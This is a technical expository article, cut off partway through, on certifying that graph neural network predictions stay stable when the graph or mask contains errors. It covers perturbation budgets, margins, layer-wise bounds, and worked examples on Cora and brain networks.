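# Certified robustness of neural predictions to errors in graphs and masks

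## Graphs, masks and what a certificate promises

A graph neural network takes as input numerical features and a graph, which consists of items (nodes) and links between pairs of them (edges). People use these networks in fraud detection, healthcare and scientific discovery. The graph is often slightly wrong because somebody measured it badly, estimated it from other data or tampered with it. Research on certified robustness tries to prove limits on how much a prediction can change when the graph, or a mask marking which data to use, contains errors.

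Cora is a citation network used as a standard test. Its nodes are 2,708 scientific papers, its 5,429 edges are citations, and the task is to sort the papers into seven classes using their words and citations. Suppose that one of the recorded citations never took place, and that a neural network assigns a class to a paper close to the false link. A librarian has to decide whether to trust the answer. She doesn't know which link is false, so she can't delete it and run the neural network again. She needs a reason to trust the answer that holds whichever link is false.

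*Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (2018) reports that a graph convolutional network (described below) correctly classified 81.0% of 1,000 test papers from the Cora citation network. For each paper, the experimenters then tried deleting every single edge within two steps of it, one at a time, and kept the most harmful deletion. Accuracy fell to 70.7%, which means that deleting one edge was enough to make the network misclassify about one paper in ten that it had classified correctly before. The same search cut accuracy from 71.6% to 62.5% on Citeseer and from 79.9% to 71.8% on Pubmed, two other citation networks.

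### The graph inside the network

The network represents the graph as an adjacency matrix $A$, which has a row and a column for every node. The entry $A_{uv}$ is 1 if an edge joins $u$ and $v$ and 0 otherwise. The node features form a second matrix $X$ with one row per node. In Cora, each row has 1,433 entries, which represent the words of the paper.

Most graph networks work by message passing: in each layer, every node updates its features from its own previous features and those of its neighbours, which the layer combines by a sum, a mean or a maximum. The best-known version is the graph convolutional layer of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*:

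$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\!\left(\hat A\,H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right),\qquad \hat A_{uv}=\frac{(A+I)_{uv}}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ holds the features of all nodes after $l$ layers, with $H^{(0)}=X$. The matrix $W^{(l)}$ contains the learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, usually the one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The identity matrix $I$ links each node to itself, so that the node keeps part of its own features, and $d_u$ is the number of edges at $u$ plus one for that self-link. The graph enters the computation through the matrix $\hat A$, called the shift operator. The last layer gives each node one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Kipf and Welling's network for Cora has two layers.

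An adjacency matrix is a special case of a mask, an array of zeros and ones that specifies which entries of an input a network may use. A zero at $A_{uv}$ keeps the features of $u$ out of the sum for $v$. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, an attention mask controls which positions in a text each position can use. A feature mask selects the columns of a data table that a model may read. The structural error is the difference between the graph or mask that the network receives and the correct one. Its unit is one edge flip for graphs, which adds or deletes an edge, and one switched entry for other masks.

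### Why edges are harder to handle than pixels

An attacker can alter every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to see, but an edge is either present or absent, so the smallest possible error is one flip. One flip can be a large change for the node concerned. If a paper has three citation links, so that $d=4$, a fourth link raises $d$ to 5. The weight of the paper's own features drops from 1/4 to 1/5, the weight of each old neighbour falls by about 11%, and a new term enters the sum. Cora papers have about four links on average, and Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* that in graphs with many such low-degree nodes, even a small number of flips can completely remove a node from its original neighbourhood. People also cannot check a large graph by eye, as they can a photograph.

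The effect of a flip also spreads through the layers. Flipping the edge between $u$ and $v$ changes the features of both nodes in the first layer. It also changes those of their neighbours, because the weights $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$ depend on the number of edges at both ends. Each further layer carries the change one hop (link) farther, so after $L$ layers it can have reached every node within $L$ hops of $u$ or $v$, but none beyond. If a network sums over neighbours without dividing by degrees, the reach is one hop shorter. Zügner and Günnemann (2019) use this limit in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, where they cut all matrices down to the neighbourhood of the node in question before starting their proof.

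Finally, the numbering of the nodes is arbitrary. If a permutation matrix $P$ reorders them, then $f(PAP^{\top},PX)=P\,f(A,X)$, so the predictions are reordered in the same way but otherwise unchanged. Two adjacency matrices can therefore differ in thousands of entries and describe the same graph. Counting flips makes sense only when both graphs number the same nodes in the same way, as when a false entry is added to a citation database, but not when comparing two molecules, for example.

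### Where wrong edges come from

People sometimes introduce wrong edges deliberately to cause a wrong prediction. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) gives the examples of fake friendships in a social network and a fraudster who manipulates hijacked accounts to change the prediction for an account he does not control.

Other errors in graphs are not deliberate. Newman (2018), in *Estimating network structure from unreliable measurements*, observes that network data are rarely complete and accurate, though most studies treat them as if they were. In biology, yeast two-hybrid screens test pairs of proteins for physical contact. According to Huang, Jedynak and Bader (2007), in *Where Have All the Interactions Gone?*, independent screens may share only a very small fraction of the interactions they detect, so either many detected links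 are false or each screen misses many true ones. Brain networks estimated from scans also contain false links and miss true ones. Le and Levin (2017), in *Estimating a network from multiple noisy realizations*, treat the networks of individual patients as noisy copies of a single network that nobody observes.

Missing records are a separate problem. *Graphs in molecular biology* distinguishes pairs that an experiment tested without finding a link from pairs that nobody tested, but data sets usually report both as the absence of an edge, a zero in the adjacency matrix. The "incomplete graph" from Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, fits this case well. It sorts all pairs of nodes into edges, non-edges and unknowns, and its completions are all the ordinary graphs that result from making each unknown an edge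 or a non-edge.

### Perturbation sets and budgets

A certificate is a proof that the prediction stays the same, or moves by at most a stated amount, over a whole perturbation set, the collection of graphs or masks that the proof covers. For graphs the usual definition goes back to Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*. They begin with a set $F$ of "fragile" pairs, whose edges an attacker controls or whose status is simply uncertain; all other pairs count as reliable. Two kinds of budget then limit the flips. Let $E$ be the edges of the received graph $G$, $E'$ those of another graph $G'$, and $E\,\triangle\,E'$ the pairs on which they disagree. The graph $G'$ belongs to the perturbation set $\mathcal Q(G)$ if

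$$E\,\triangle\,E'\subseteq F,\qquad |E\,\triangle\,E'|\le r,\qquad |E_v\,\triangle\,E'_v|\le b_v\ \text{ for every node } v,$$

where $E_v$ denotes the edges at $v$. The number $r$ is the global budget and $b_v$ the local budget of node $v$. With $F=E$ the set contains deletions only. A local budget excludes graphs in which all the flips fall on one node and replace its whole neighbourhood. Zügner and Günnemann use the same pair of budgets for errors in binary node features, with one limit per node and one for the graph.

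Such sets are too large to check exhaustively, which is why certification relies on proofs. Cora has 3,665,278 pairs of papers, so there are as many graphs one flip away from the recorded one, nearly seven trillion two flips away, and about $8\times10^{18}$ three flips away.

The definition does not depend on the cause of an error. Let $G^*$ be the correct graph. If $G^*$ lies in $\mathcal Q(G)$ and the prediction is constant over $\mathcal Q(G)$, then the network would have made the same prediction on $G^*$, whether $G$ differs from it because of a fraudster, a faulty instrument or a missing record. Bojchevski and Günnemann call this "treating nature as an adversary". This view is pessimistic for accidental errors. In the Cora experiment, deleting an edge at random lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 78.5%, a quarter of the loss from the worst deletion.

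The guarantee applies only if $G^*$ lies in the set, which the certificate cannot establish. That knowledge has to come from whoever collected the data. If a twentieth of Cora's citations were spurious, the recorded graph would contain about 271 wrong edges, but certified methods still cover only restricted attack models and modest perturbation budgets, according to the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026). The problem is slightly less severe because only errors near the paper being classified affect a two-layer network's prediction, and accidental errors scatter over the whole graph, whereas an attacker would concentrate them.

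### Margin, radius and the two promises

Let $c$ be the class that the network predicts on the received graph, and $s_k(G')$ the score of class $k$ on a graph $G'$. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus that of the runner-up:

$$m(G')=s_c(G')-\max_{k\neq c}s_k(G'),\qquad m^*=\min_{G'\in\mathcal Q(G)}m(G').$$

If the worst-case margin $m^*$ is positive, no graph in the set changes the label. Computing $m^*$ exactly is hard. Lu and colleagues note that the decision problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm for it stays fast on large inputs. Many methods therefore compute a lower bound on $m^*$. A positive bound certifies the prediction, but a negative one may mean either that the label is fragile or that the bound is too low.

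A sound method never certifies a prediction that some graph in the set would change. A complete method certifies every prediction that no graph in the set can change. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, call a method "exact" only if it is both sound and complete. They also warn that a failed search for an attack does not prove that a prediction is robust, since a better search might succeed. A successful attack with five flips does show that the label is not robust to five flips.

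The certified radius of a prediction is the largest size of structural error for which a method proves that the prediction doesn't change. If the method is sound but incomplete, this can be much smaller than the true radius, the largest size at which no error changes the label. Certified accuracy is the share of test cases that are both correct and certified at a given radius; at radius zero it is ordinary accuracy. The exhaustive search on Cora is in effect a sound and complete method for a tiny perturbation set, so its result of 70.7% is the certified accuracy for one deletion within two hops.

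Certificates make two different promises. One limits how far the output moves:

$$\|f(G')-f(G)\|\le C\cdot \mathrm{dist}(G,G').$$

The smallest $C$ for which this always holds is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change, given a way to measure each. In practice, one proves a larger $C$ by bounding the error layer by layer. The other guarantee, that the label stays the same, can follow from this bound. If one flip changes every score by at most $C$, then $r$ flips lower the predicted class's score by at most $Cr$ and raise the runner-up's by at most $Cr$, so the label cannot change as long as $2Cr<m(G)$. With a margin of 1.2 and $C=0.25$, the bound guarantees the label for two flips but not for three.

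A certified label does not imply that the output changes little. With two classes, the probability of the predicted class could fall from 0.99 to 0.51 without changing the label. A network that predicts a quantity, such as the energy of a molecule, has no label, so only a bound on the change in its output is useful. Such a bound can be true but vacuous, meaning that it is no smaller than the largest change the output could undergo anyway. For example, a proof that a probability moves by at most 40 adds nothing, because a probability cannot move by more than 1.

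### A stable answer can be wrong

Both guarantees concern the stability of a prediction, not its correctness. Gosch and colleagues state formally that a constant classifier has no adversarial examples on any graph, so a network that puts every paper in the same class has an unlimited certified radius. If a network misclassifies a paper and a certificate covers the case, the certificate proves that the network would have made the same mistake with the correct graph.

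Certified accuracy penalizes the constant classifier because it counts only correct predictions, but it assumes that the correct label is the same for every graph in the perturbation set. Gosch and colleagues tested that assumption on artificial graphs. Their generator gives each node one of two classes at random, draws its features from a distribution that depends on the class, and links nodes with a probability that depends on whether their classes match. Since the rule is known, one can compute a node's more likely class for any version of the graph. For most nodes, the commonly used perturbation sets included a large fraction of graphs on which the more likely class had changed. All the networks they examined often kept their original prediction on those graphs. Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness, and it made up a considerable part of what the usual measures count as robustness.

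The importance of the finding depends on what the perturbation set represents. A paper's subject does not change because a database lost two of its citations, so it is right to assume a fixed label for recording errors, even if the remaining citations suggest a different subject. But when the actual relationships change, as when an account gains a new group of contacts, the correct label may change too, and a large certified radius is no longer clearly desirable.

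### Errors at prediction time and errors in training

The certificates of Bojchevski and Günnemann, of Zügner and Günnemann, and of Liu and colleagues all take the trained weights as fixed and concern errors in the graph at prediction time. Researchers who study attacks call tampering at this stage evasion, and tampering with the training data poisoning. Accidental errors can also enter at either stage.

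On a single large graph, errors at test time are hard to separate from errors during training, as Zügner and colleagues stress. Kipf and Welling train on Cora with only 20 labelled papers per class, but they use the features and links of all 2,708 papers. A false citation next to a test paper is therefore present during training and can affect the weights. Let $\theta(G)$ be the weights produced by training on the observed graph $G$, and let $G^*$ be the correct graph. A certificate for fixed weights proves that the network with weights $\theta(G)$ gives the same answer on $G$ and $G^*$. The librarian may instead want to know what a network trained on the correct graph, with weights $\theta(G^*)$, would have answered. If the network was trained on a separate, reliable graph, the two questions are the same. Otherwise the second is much harder, because training on each graph in the perturbation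 set can produce different weights.

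## From a structural error to a bound on the output, layer by layer

Once training has fixed the weights, a wrong edge can affect the output only through the matrix that mixes the features of neighbouring nodes, which appears once in every layer. The simplest certificate therefore bounds how much the error in each layer's matrix can change the output, adds up these bounds, and compares the total with the margin. The argument uses little more than the triangle inequality, and most later methods improve on one of its steps.

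### The derivation

The calculation is cleanest for a network that takes plain averages. Let $\deg(u)$ be the number of edges at node $u$, without the self-link, and let

$$\bar A_{uv}=\frac{(A+I)_{uv}}{\deg(u)+1}.$$

Each row of $\bar A$ sums to 1, so multiplying by $\bar A$ replaces the features of a node by the average over the node and its neighbours. This is the row-normalised adjacency matrix. It differs from the shift operator of Kipf and Welling, which also divides by the degrees of the neighbours. The network computes

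$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\!\left(\bar A\,H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right),\qquad H^{(0)}=X,\qquad l=0,\dots,L-1,$$

where $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer omits it, so that scores can be negative. There are no biases, the constants that many networks add in each layer.

Let $\|H\|$ be the largest Euclidean norm of any row of $H$, where each row holds one node's features. Suppose that no node has input features longer than $B$ and that no weight matrix stretches a vector by more than a factor $w$. An average of vectors is never longer than the longest of them, so $\|\bar A H\|\le\|H\|$. Multiplying by a weight matrix gives $\|HW\|\le w\|H\|$. ReLU never moves two vectors farther apart and leaves the zero vector at zero, so it never lengthens a vector. After $l$ layers, the features therefore have length at most $w^lB$, whatever the graph.

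Now let $A'$ be another graph in the perturbation set and $H'$ the features that the same network computes on it. Adding and subtracting $\bar A H'W$ splits the difference between the two networks within one layer:

$$\bar A'H'W-\bar A HW=\underbrace{(\bar A'-\bar A)H'W}_{\text{new error}}+\underbrace{\bar A(H'-H)W}_{\text{inherited error}}.$$

The new error arises because the two matrices mix the same features differently. The inherited error comes from features that already differed when they entered the layer. Let

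$$\eta=\max_u\sum_v\left|\bar A'_{uv}-\bar A_{uv}\right|$$

be the largest row sum of absolute changes in the normalised adjacency matrix, and let $e_l=\|H'^{(l)}-H^{(l)}\|$ be the error after $l$ layers. The new error has length at most $\eta\cdot w^lB\cdot w$ and the inherited error at most $w\,e_l$, so

$$e_{l+1}\le w^{l+1}B\eta+w\,e_l,\qquad e_0=0.$$

This gives $e_1\le wB\eta$, then $e_2\le w^2B\eta+w^2B\eta=2w^2B\eta$. Every further layer multiplies the existing error by $w$ and adds one more term of the same size. The result is

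$$e_L\le L\,w^L B\,\eta.$$

The factor $L$ comes from changing the graph in each of the $L$ layers. Suppose we start with the network on the received graph and replace $\bar A$ with $\bar A'$ one layer at a time. Each replacement moves the output by at most $w^LB\eta$, and after $L$ replacements the network runs entirely on the other graph. The total change is a telescoping sum, in which the intermediate outputs cancel, so it is at most $Lw^LB\eta$. If the input features also contain errors, of length at most $\xi$ per node, the recursion starts from $e_0=\xi$ and the bound becomes $w^L(\xi+LB\eta)$.

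### The effect of degree

Only $\eta$ depends on the structural error, and for a single edge it has an exact value. Suppose somebody adds an edge at a node of degree $d$. Its row had $d+1$ entries equal to $1/(d+1)$. Each of them falls to $1/(d+2)$, and a new entry $1/(d+2)$ appears. The absolute changes sum to

$$(d+1)\left(\frac1{d+1}-\frac1{d+2}\right)+\frac1{d+2}=\frac{2}{d+2}.$$

That is 0.4 for a node of degree 3 and 0.02 for a node of degree 98. Deleting an edge from a node of degree $d$ undoes an addition at degree $d-1$, so the value is $2/(d+1)$. A Cora paper with the typical four links therefore also has a value of 0.4 if it loses one. Adding or deleting an edge changes only the rows of its two endpoints, and $\eta$ is the larger of their two values. For a false citation between a paper with few links and a survey with many, $\eta$ is the value for the paper with few links.

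A single layer can reach the bound of 0.4. If a node and its three neighbours all have the feature vector $-x$, where $x$ has length 1, adding a neighbour with the vector $+x$ moves the average from $-x$ to $-0.6x$, a change of exactly 0.4. When features cannot be negative, as with word counts, the largest possible change is about 0.28.

With several errors, $\eta$ depends on how many fall on the same node. Under a local budget of $b_u$ flips at node $u$, with $b_u\le\deg(u)$, the worst case is to delete $b_u$ edges, which changes the row by $2b_u/(\deg(u)+1)$. The global budget does not affect $\eta$, so hundreds of false citations, spread so that no paper receives more than one, have the same $\eta$ as the single most harmful of them. But one poorly connected node can make the bound too large to be useful for the whole graph. With two layers, this happens when a node loses its only link,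 which changes its row by 1.

Keeping the nodes separate avoids this. Let $\eta_u$ be the change in row $u$ alone. The same recursion, applied to each node instead of the longest row, gives for node $v$

$$e_v^{(L)}\le w^LB\sum_{k=0}^{L-1}\left(\bar A^k\eta\right)_v,$$

where $\eta$ now stands for the list of all $\eta_u$. The term $(\bar A^k\eta)_v$ is the average of $\eta_u$ over the endpoints of a random walk that starts at $v$ and takes $k$ steps, at each step staying put or moving to a neighbour with equal probability. Errors more than $L-1$ steps away do not count.

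In a two-layer network with $w=B=1$, a false link between a paper of degree 3 and a survey of degree 98 gives a sum of $0.4+0.4/4=0.5$ for the paper and $0.02+0.02/99$, or about 0.0202, for the survey. An original neighbour of the paper, also of degree 3, gets 0.1 because its own row is intact and the paper contributes a quarter of its average. The simpler formula $Lw^LB\eta$ gives 0.8 for all three.

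### From the bound to a label

A bound on the length of the change in the score vector becomes a certificate through the margin. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the scores of a node. The difference between the predicted class $c$ and a rival $k$ changes by $\Delta_c-\Delta_k$, and this is at most $\sqrt2\,\|\Delta\|$, with equality when one score falls by as much as the other rises and the rest stay where they are. The label is therefore safe if

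$$m(G)>\sqrt2\,L\,w^LB\,\eta.$$

A bound $C$ on the Euclidean length of the change in the score vector requires a margin of $\sqrt2\,C$, whereas a bound $C$ on the change in each score separately requires $2C$, because a vector of length at most $C$ cannot change two scores by $C$ at once.

In the example with $L=2$, $w=1$, $B=1$ and $\eta=0.4$, the output moves by at most 0.8, and the label is safe if its margin exceeds 1.13. The score vector has length at most $w^LB=1$, so no margin can exceed $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The certificate therefore covers only predictions whose margin is more than 80% of this maximum. The bound for the individual node, 0.5, lowers the required margin to 0.71, half the maximum.

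The derived bound becomes less useful as layers are added. Two output vectors of length at most $w^LB$ differ by at most $2w^LB$, regardless of the graph. With $\eta=0.4$, the derived bound at five layers is $5\times0.4\times w^5B=2w^5B$, which equals this trivial limit, so the bound is vacuous at five or more layers. Smaller weights or features do not help, because $w$ and $B$ scale both bounds equally. For one added edge at a node of degree $d$, the bound becomes vacuous at $d+2$ layers.

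Labels can no longer be certified at about half that depth. Since no margin exceeds $\sqrt2\,w^LB$, the condition above can hold only if $L\eta<1$. With $\eta=0.4$, no prediction of a three-layer network can meet it, however confident. With only one false edge, the node-by-node sum can grow more slowly, because the random walk leaves the damaged node. But if every node has degree 3 and may have gained one false edge, every $\eta_u$ equals 0.4 and the two bounds are equal.

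### Where the assumptions enter

The certificate requires a bound $B$ on the Euclidean norm of the feature vectors. A Cora paper that uses 100 of the 1,433 listed words has a feature vector of norm 10, which makes the bound ten times larger than for vectors of norm 1. Dividing each row by its norm sets $B=1$. If the features are amounts of money with no upper limit, no finite certificate exists. A new neighbour with the value 1,000 moves the average at a node of degree 3 by about 200 if the old values were near zero, and a larger value moves it further.

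Averaging matters just as much. A network that sums over neighbours uses $A+I$ without normalisation. One new edge then changes a row by 1 at every degree, so well-connected nodes lose their protection. The rows also no longer sum to 1. If $D$ is the largest degree in either graph, each layer can multiply both features and errors by $w(D+1)$, and the recursion gives

$$e_L\le L\,w^L(D+1)^{L-1}B\,\eta,\qquad \eta=1.$$

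For two layers, $w=B=1$ and $D=98$, the bound is 198. In such a network, a node of degree 3 whose neighbours also have degree 3 has a score vector of length at most 16, so the hub elsewhere in the graph makes the bound too large to be useful for that node. The node-by-node version partly fixes this.

Kipf and Welling's symmetric normalisation has a milder version of the same problem. A hub with 98 neighbours that have no other links has a row sum of about 7 in their matrix, so one usually measures the error in that matrix by the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector.

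Biases cancel when we take the difference between the two networks, but they invalidate the estimate $w^lB$ for the features. If each layer adds a vector of length at most $\beta$, the limit $F_l$ on the feature length obeys $F_{l+1}\le wF_l+\beta$, and the new error in each layer grows accordingly. In the two-layer example, $\beta=1$ raises the bound from 0.8 to 1.2. The certificate still holds, but biases loosen it more as depth increases. The same correction works for an activation function that does not map zero to zero, such as the logistic function.

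### Directed graphs with weighted edges

Many real graphs have directions and weights. Detering, Grell and Meyer-Brandis (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Global-Local Control of Dynamic Networks*, study a regulator who injects capital into a network of banks. An edge from one bank to another carries the size of a debt, and a message passing network chooses the total budget and its allocation. Each layer joins a bank's own features with an aggregate over the banks that owe it money and another over the banks that it owes. For a network with $L$ such layers they prove

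$$\|f(X,A)-f(X',A')\|\le q^L\|X-X'\|_F+\alpha\left(1+q+\dots+q^{L-1}\right)\|A-A'\|.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the norm of $A-A'$ is the spectral norm. The factor $q$ is the product of the steepest slope of the activation function, the weight norm and the norm $a$ of the aggregation step. The prefactor $\alpha$ contains the largest feature value, the square root of the number of nodes times the number of features, and a constant $c$ that relates changes in the aggregation to changes in $A$.

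The two terms correspond to the feature error $\xi$ and the edge error $\eta$ above. A geometric sum replaces the factor $L$ because Detering and colleagues assume a bounded activation function. Features then have the same upper limit in every layer, even with biases, and each layer adds an error of constant size, which each later layer multiplies by $q$. For $q<1$ the sum stays bounded at any depth, for $q=1$ it equals $L$, and for $q>1$ it grows exponentially with depth.

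Their estimate of $a$ shows which of these cases to expect. If all edges have weight 1 and every node has four incoming and four outgoing edges, the formula for averages gives $a\le\sqrt3\approx1.73$, and the one for sums gives $a\le\sqrt{33}\approx5.74$. With slopes and weight norms of 1, five layers can multiply an error in the input features by up to 15.6 under averaging and by up to about 6,300 under summation. When degrees vary, the limit for averages depends on the ratio of the largest to the smallest degree, so averaging has the clearest advantage when nodes have similar degrees. In the banking experiments, however, averaging did not always perform better than summing, possibly because it can distinguish fewer graphs.

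For sums, the constant $c$ is $\sqrt2$ for all graphs. For averages, a finite $c$ exists only if the weights stay bounded and the set of edges stays the same, because adding an edge can make the average jump. Suppose three incoming edges of weight 1 each bring the value 1, so that the average is 1. A fourth edge with a weight of one millionth adds practically nothing to the sum but raises the count to four, so the average drops to about 0.75. The drop remains about this large however small the new weight is, so no constant multiple of $\|A-A'\|$ can bound it. The theorem for averages therefore covers a debt recorded with the wrong amount, but not a missing or invented one. The bound $Lw^LB\eta$ does cover added and deleted edges, because $\eta$ measures the change after normalisation and so already includes the jump.

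A further theorem extends the bound to the network's action probabilities, provided the set of permitted actions stays the same. This condition matters because banks in default may not receive capital, and the mask that removes their actions can switch abruptly. The theorem multiplies the bound by half the square root of the number of nodes and by the norms of the output weights. For 200 banks, four features, one layer, summation, and all remaining constants equal to 1, the formula gives a bound of 566 on the change in a probability caused by one wrong edge of weight 1. The formula shows which quantities matter, but as a certificate it would be vacuous here, since a probability can change by at most 1.

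Navarro, Azizpour and Segarra (2026), in *Adaptive Node Feature Selection for Graph Neural Networks*, use the row-normalised matrix and come closer to the derivation above. They compare the output on the actual data with the output on an idealised version, in which no edge joins nodes of different classes and all nodes of a class share the same features. With an activation slope of at most $\tau$, their bound consists of $\tau^Lw^L$ times the sum of two terms. One term compares the edges with the classes and weights the mismatches by the differences between node features. The other is

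$$(L-1)\left(1+\sqrt N\right)\|A-A^*\|_F\,\|X\|_F,$$

where $N$ is the number of nodes and $A^*$ the idealised graph. For two layers on Cora, with feature vectors of length 1 and a single edge between classes, this term alone is about 3,900. The outputs for all 2,708 papers together cannot differ by more than 104 in the same norm. Two choices account for most of the gap. The Frobenius norm adds up the features of all nodes, although the error starts at two of them, and the difference $A-A^*$ is taken before normalisation, so an edge at a hub counts as much as an edge at an isolated paper.

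Navarro and colleagues wanted to explain when edges make a feature useful or harmful, and the form of the bound is enough for that. Their experiments confirm that a thoroughly wrong graph greatly reduces accuracy. On Pubmed, a graph convolutional network reached 88.85% accuracy with the real citations as edges and 67.07% with the same number of random edges. A network that ignored the graph reached 88.65%.

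### When the graph is an estimate

All these bounds take the size of the structural error as given. When the graph comes from a statistical procedure, that procedure can often supply this size. If the correct graph lies in the perturbation set with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every certificate over that set holds for the correct graph with at least that probability. The step from graph to output is still proved, so the only uncertainty is whether the set is large enough to contain the correct graph.

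In an early example, Mei and Moura (2017, *Signal Processing on Graphs*) estimate a weighted, directed graph from $K$ successive measurements at $N$ nodes, such as daily temperatures at 150 weather stations over a year. Under their assumptions, the spectral norm of the error $\hat A-A$ is at most of order $\sqrt{\log N/K}$, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as $K$ grows. Halving this bound takes four times as many measurements. They also bound the additional squared error of forecasts made with the estimated graph.

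In *Spatiotemporal Forecasting Meets Efficiency*, Einizade, Malliaros and Giraldo (2024) extend the model to a neural network and bound the change in its forecast using a limit $\delta$ on the spectral norm of the graph error, which the earlier estimate provides. The forecast uses powers of the adjacency matrix up to $A^M$, and they bound the error in the $i$-th power by $(R+\delta)^i-R^i$, where $R$ is an upper bound on the norms of the powers of the correct matrix. With $R=1$ and $\delta=0.4$, this gives 0.96 for the second power and 4.38 for the fifth. If the estimated matrix also had norm at most 1, the telescoping argument would give $i\delta$, which is 0.8 for the second power and 2 for the fifth.

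Mei and Moura's result relies on assumptions that may not hold in practice: the data follow their linear model, the process is stationary and the true graph has few edges. Their lemma also leaves its universal constants unspecified, so it establishes how fast the error shrinks but doesn't give the numerical bound that a certificate needs.

Brain networks allow a more concrete calculation. Researchers record the activity of $p$ brain regions at $T$ points in time, compute the covariance of every pair of regions, and draw an edge where it exceeds a threshold $\delta$. Castellani, Wheelock and colleagues (2026), in *Bias, Measurement Error, and Double-Dipping*, treat the result as a noisy version of a true network that nobody observes. Let $\Sigma_{jk}$ be the true covariance of regions $j$ and $k$. With independent time points and a normal approximation, the probability that the edge status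 of the pair is wrong is

$$\pi_{jk}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\Sigma_{jk}-\delta|\sqrt T}{\sqrt{v_{jk}}}\right),\qquad v_{jk}=\Sigma_{jj}\Sigma_{kk}+\Sigma_{jk}^2,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below $z$. Take two regions with variance 1 and covariance 0.5, and a threshold of 0.3. With 25 time points the edge is missing with a probability of about 19%, with 100 points 3.7%, and with 400 points 0.02%. For a pair with a true covariance of 0.31, even 400 points leave an error probability of 42%.

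These probabilities determine the set $F$ of fragile pairs in the definition of Bojchevski and Günnemann. Castellani and colleagues use a parcellation of the brain into 106 regions for one of their data sets, which gives 5,565 pairs. If each pair outside $F$ has an error probability of at most 0.05/5,565, or about one in 110,000, we can be 95% sure that none of them is wrong, even though errors from the same recording depend on each other. This error probability corresponds to a distance of 4.29 standard errors from the threshold. The distance can be measured from the estimated covariance, because a pair that looks reliable is wrong only if its estimate is off by more than that distance. With $v_{jk}=1.25$, the fragile pairs are all those within 0.24 of the threshold at 400 time points, and all those within 0.76 at 40 time points, which is practically every pair.

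A local budget allows a few errors at each region. In a two-layer network, the simple bound can certify the label of a region with ten neighbours only if $2\eta<1$. If all the regions involved have ten neighbours, this allows two wrong edges per region but not three. By Markov's inequality, the probability of three or more errors at a region is at most a third of their expected number. For the region and its neighbours to stay within budget with 95% probability, this argument requires an average error probability of at most 0.013% per pair. With 400 time points, the pair with covariance 0.5 has an error probability slightly above this limit. A much weaker requirement would be enough if the errors were independent, but there is no reason to assume this when they come from the same recording.

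The 95% refers to all recordings, whether or not they lead to a certificate. Suppose a method certifies one prediction in ten. The perturbation set may miss the correct graph in 5% of recordings, and in the worst case every one of those recordings has a certified prediction. Half of the certified predictions would then lack the protection they appear to have.

In brain networks, the covariance matrix usually serves as the feature matrix too, so the recursion starts from a feature error $\xi$ that comes from the same noise as the wrong edges. With 106 regions, 40 time points and $v_{jk}=1.25$, the noise in one region's row of features has a typical length of 1.8, while the row itself has a length of about 3.2 if the region's covariance with every other region is 0.3. A longer recording reduces both the feature error and the edge errors, but a certificate for the edges alone would leave out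 this large feature error.

For a linear model, Castellani and colleagues compare the average squared error with and without message passing; they do not certify individual predictions. They show that using an estimated graph in place of the true one adds at most $C(1+1/T)\sqrt\rho$ to their upper bound on the difference, where $\rho$ is the probability that at least one edge is wrong and $C$ does not depend on $T$ or the threshold. They also measured the effect of estimated graphs on the diagnosis of autism from brain scans. With windows of 25 time points, a model without a graph was right in 65.1% of cases. Accuracy rose to 66.8% with a graph estimated from the full recording, which stood in for the true one, and fell to 64.1% with a graph from another short window of the same person. Estimating the edges from a short window thus lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on average, enough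 to cancel the benefit of having a graph. In this setting, the worst-case set would have contained almost every possible network.

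## Stability bounds for graph filters, worst case and average

In the layer-by-layer bound, each layer mixes a node's features once with those of its direct neighbours. Many graph networks use more general layers built from graph filters, which combine information from several distances at once. Analysing these filters through the eigenvalues of the shift operator separates the effect of the trained weights from that of the graph and explains why some networks amplify a structural error more than others.

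### Filters and frequency response

Suppose that every node carries one number, such as the temperature at a weather station. The vector $x$ of all $N$ numbers is a graph signal. Multiplying $x$ by the shift operator $S$ replaces each value by a weighted sum of the values nearby, and multiplying by $S^k$ brings in values from up to $k$ hops away. A graph filter is a polynomial in $S$:

$$H(S)\,x=h_0x+h_1Sx+h_2S^2x+\dots+h_KS^Kx.$$

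Training determines the coefficients $h_k$. If $S$ is symmetric, it has $N$ perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$ of length 1, with $Sv_i=\lambda_iv_i$. Since $S^kv_i=\lambda_i^kv_i$, the filter multiplies each eigenvector by a number:

$$H(S)\,v_i=h(\lambda_i)\,v_i,\qquad h(\lambda)=h_0+h_1\lambda+\dots+h_K\lambda^K.$$

The function $h$ is the frequency response of the filter and is the same for every graph. The graph determines only the eigenvectors used to decompose the signal and the points $\lambda_i$ at which $h$ is evaluated.

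Frequency makes most sense for the Laplacian, which is the diagonal degree matrix minus the adjacency matrix. Its eigenvectors are signals on the nodes, and those with larger eigenvalues vary more between neighbours. For two linked nodes, the signal $(1,1)$ has eigenvalue 0 and the signal $(1,-1)$ has eigenvalue 2. A structural error changes the eigenvalues and rotates the eigenvectors. If the filter's response is steep, a small change in an eigenvalue can change the output a lot.

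### Absolute and relative errors

Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro (2019), in *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks*, consider filters whose response never exceeds 1 in absolute value. They call a filter Lipschitz with constant $C$ if

$$|h(\lambda_2)-h(\lambda_1)|\le C\,|\lambda_2-\lambda_1|.$$

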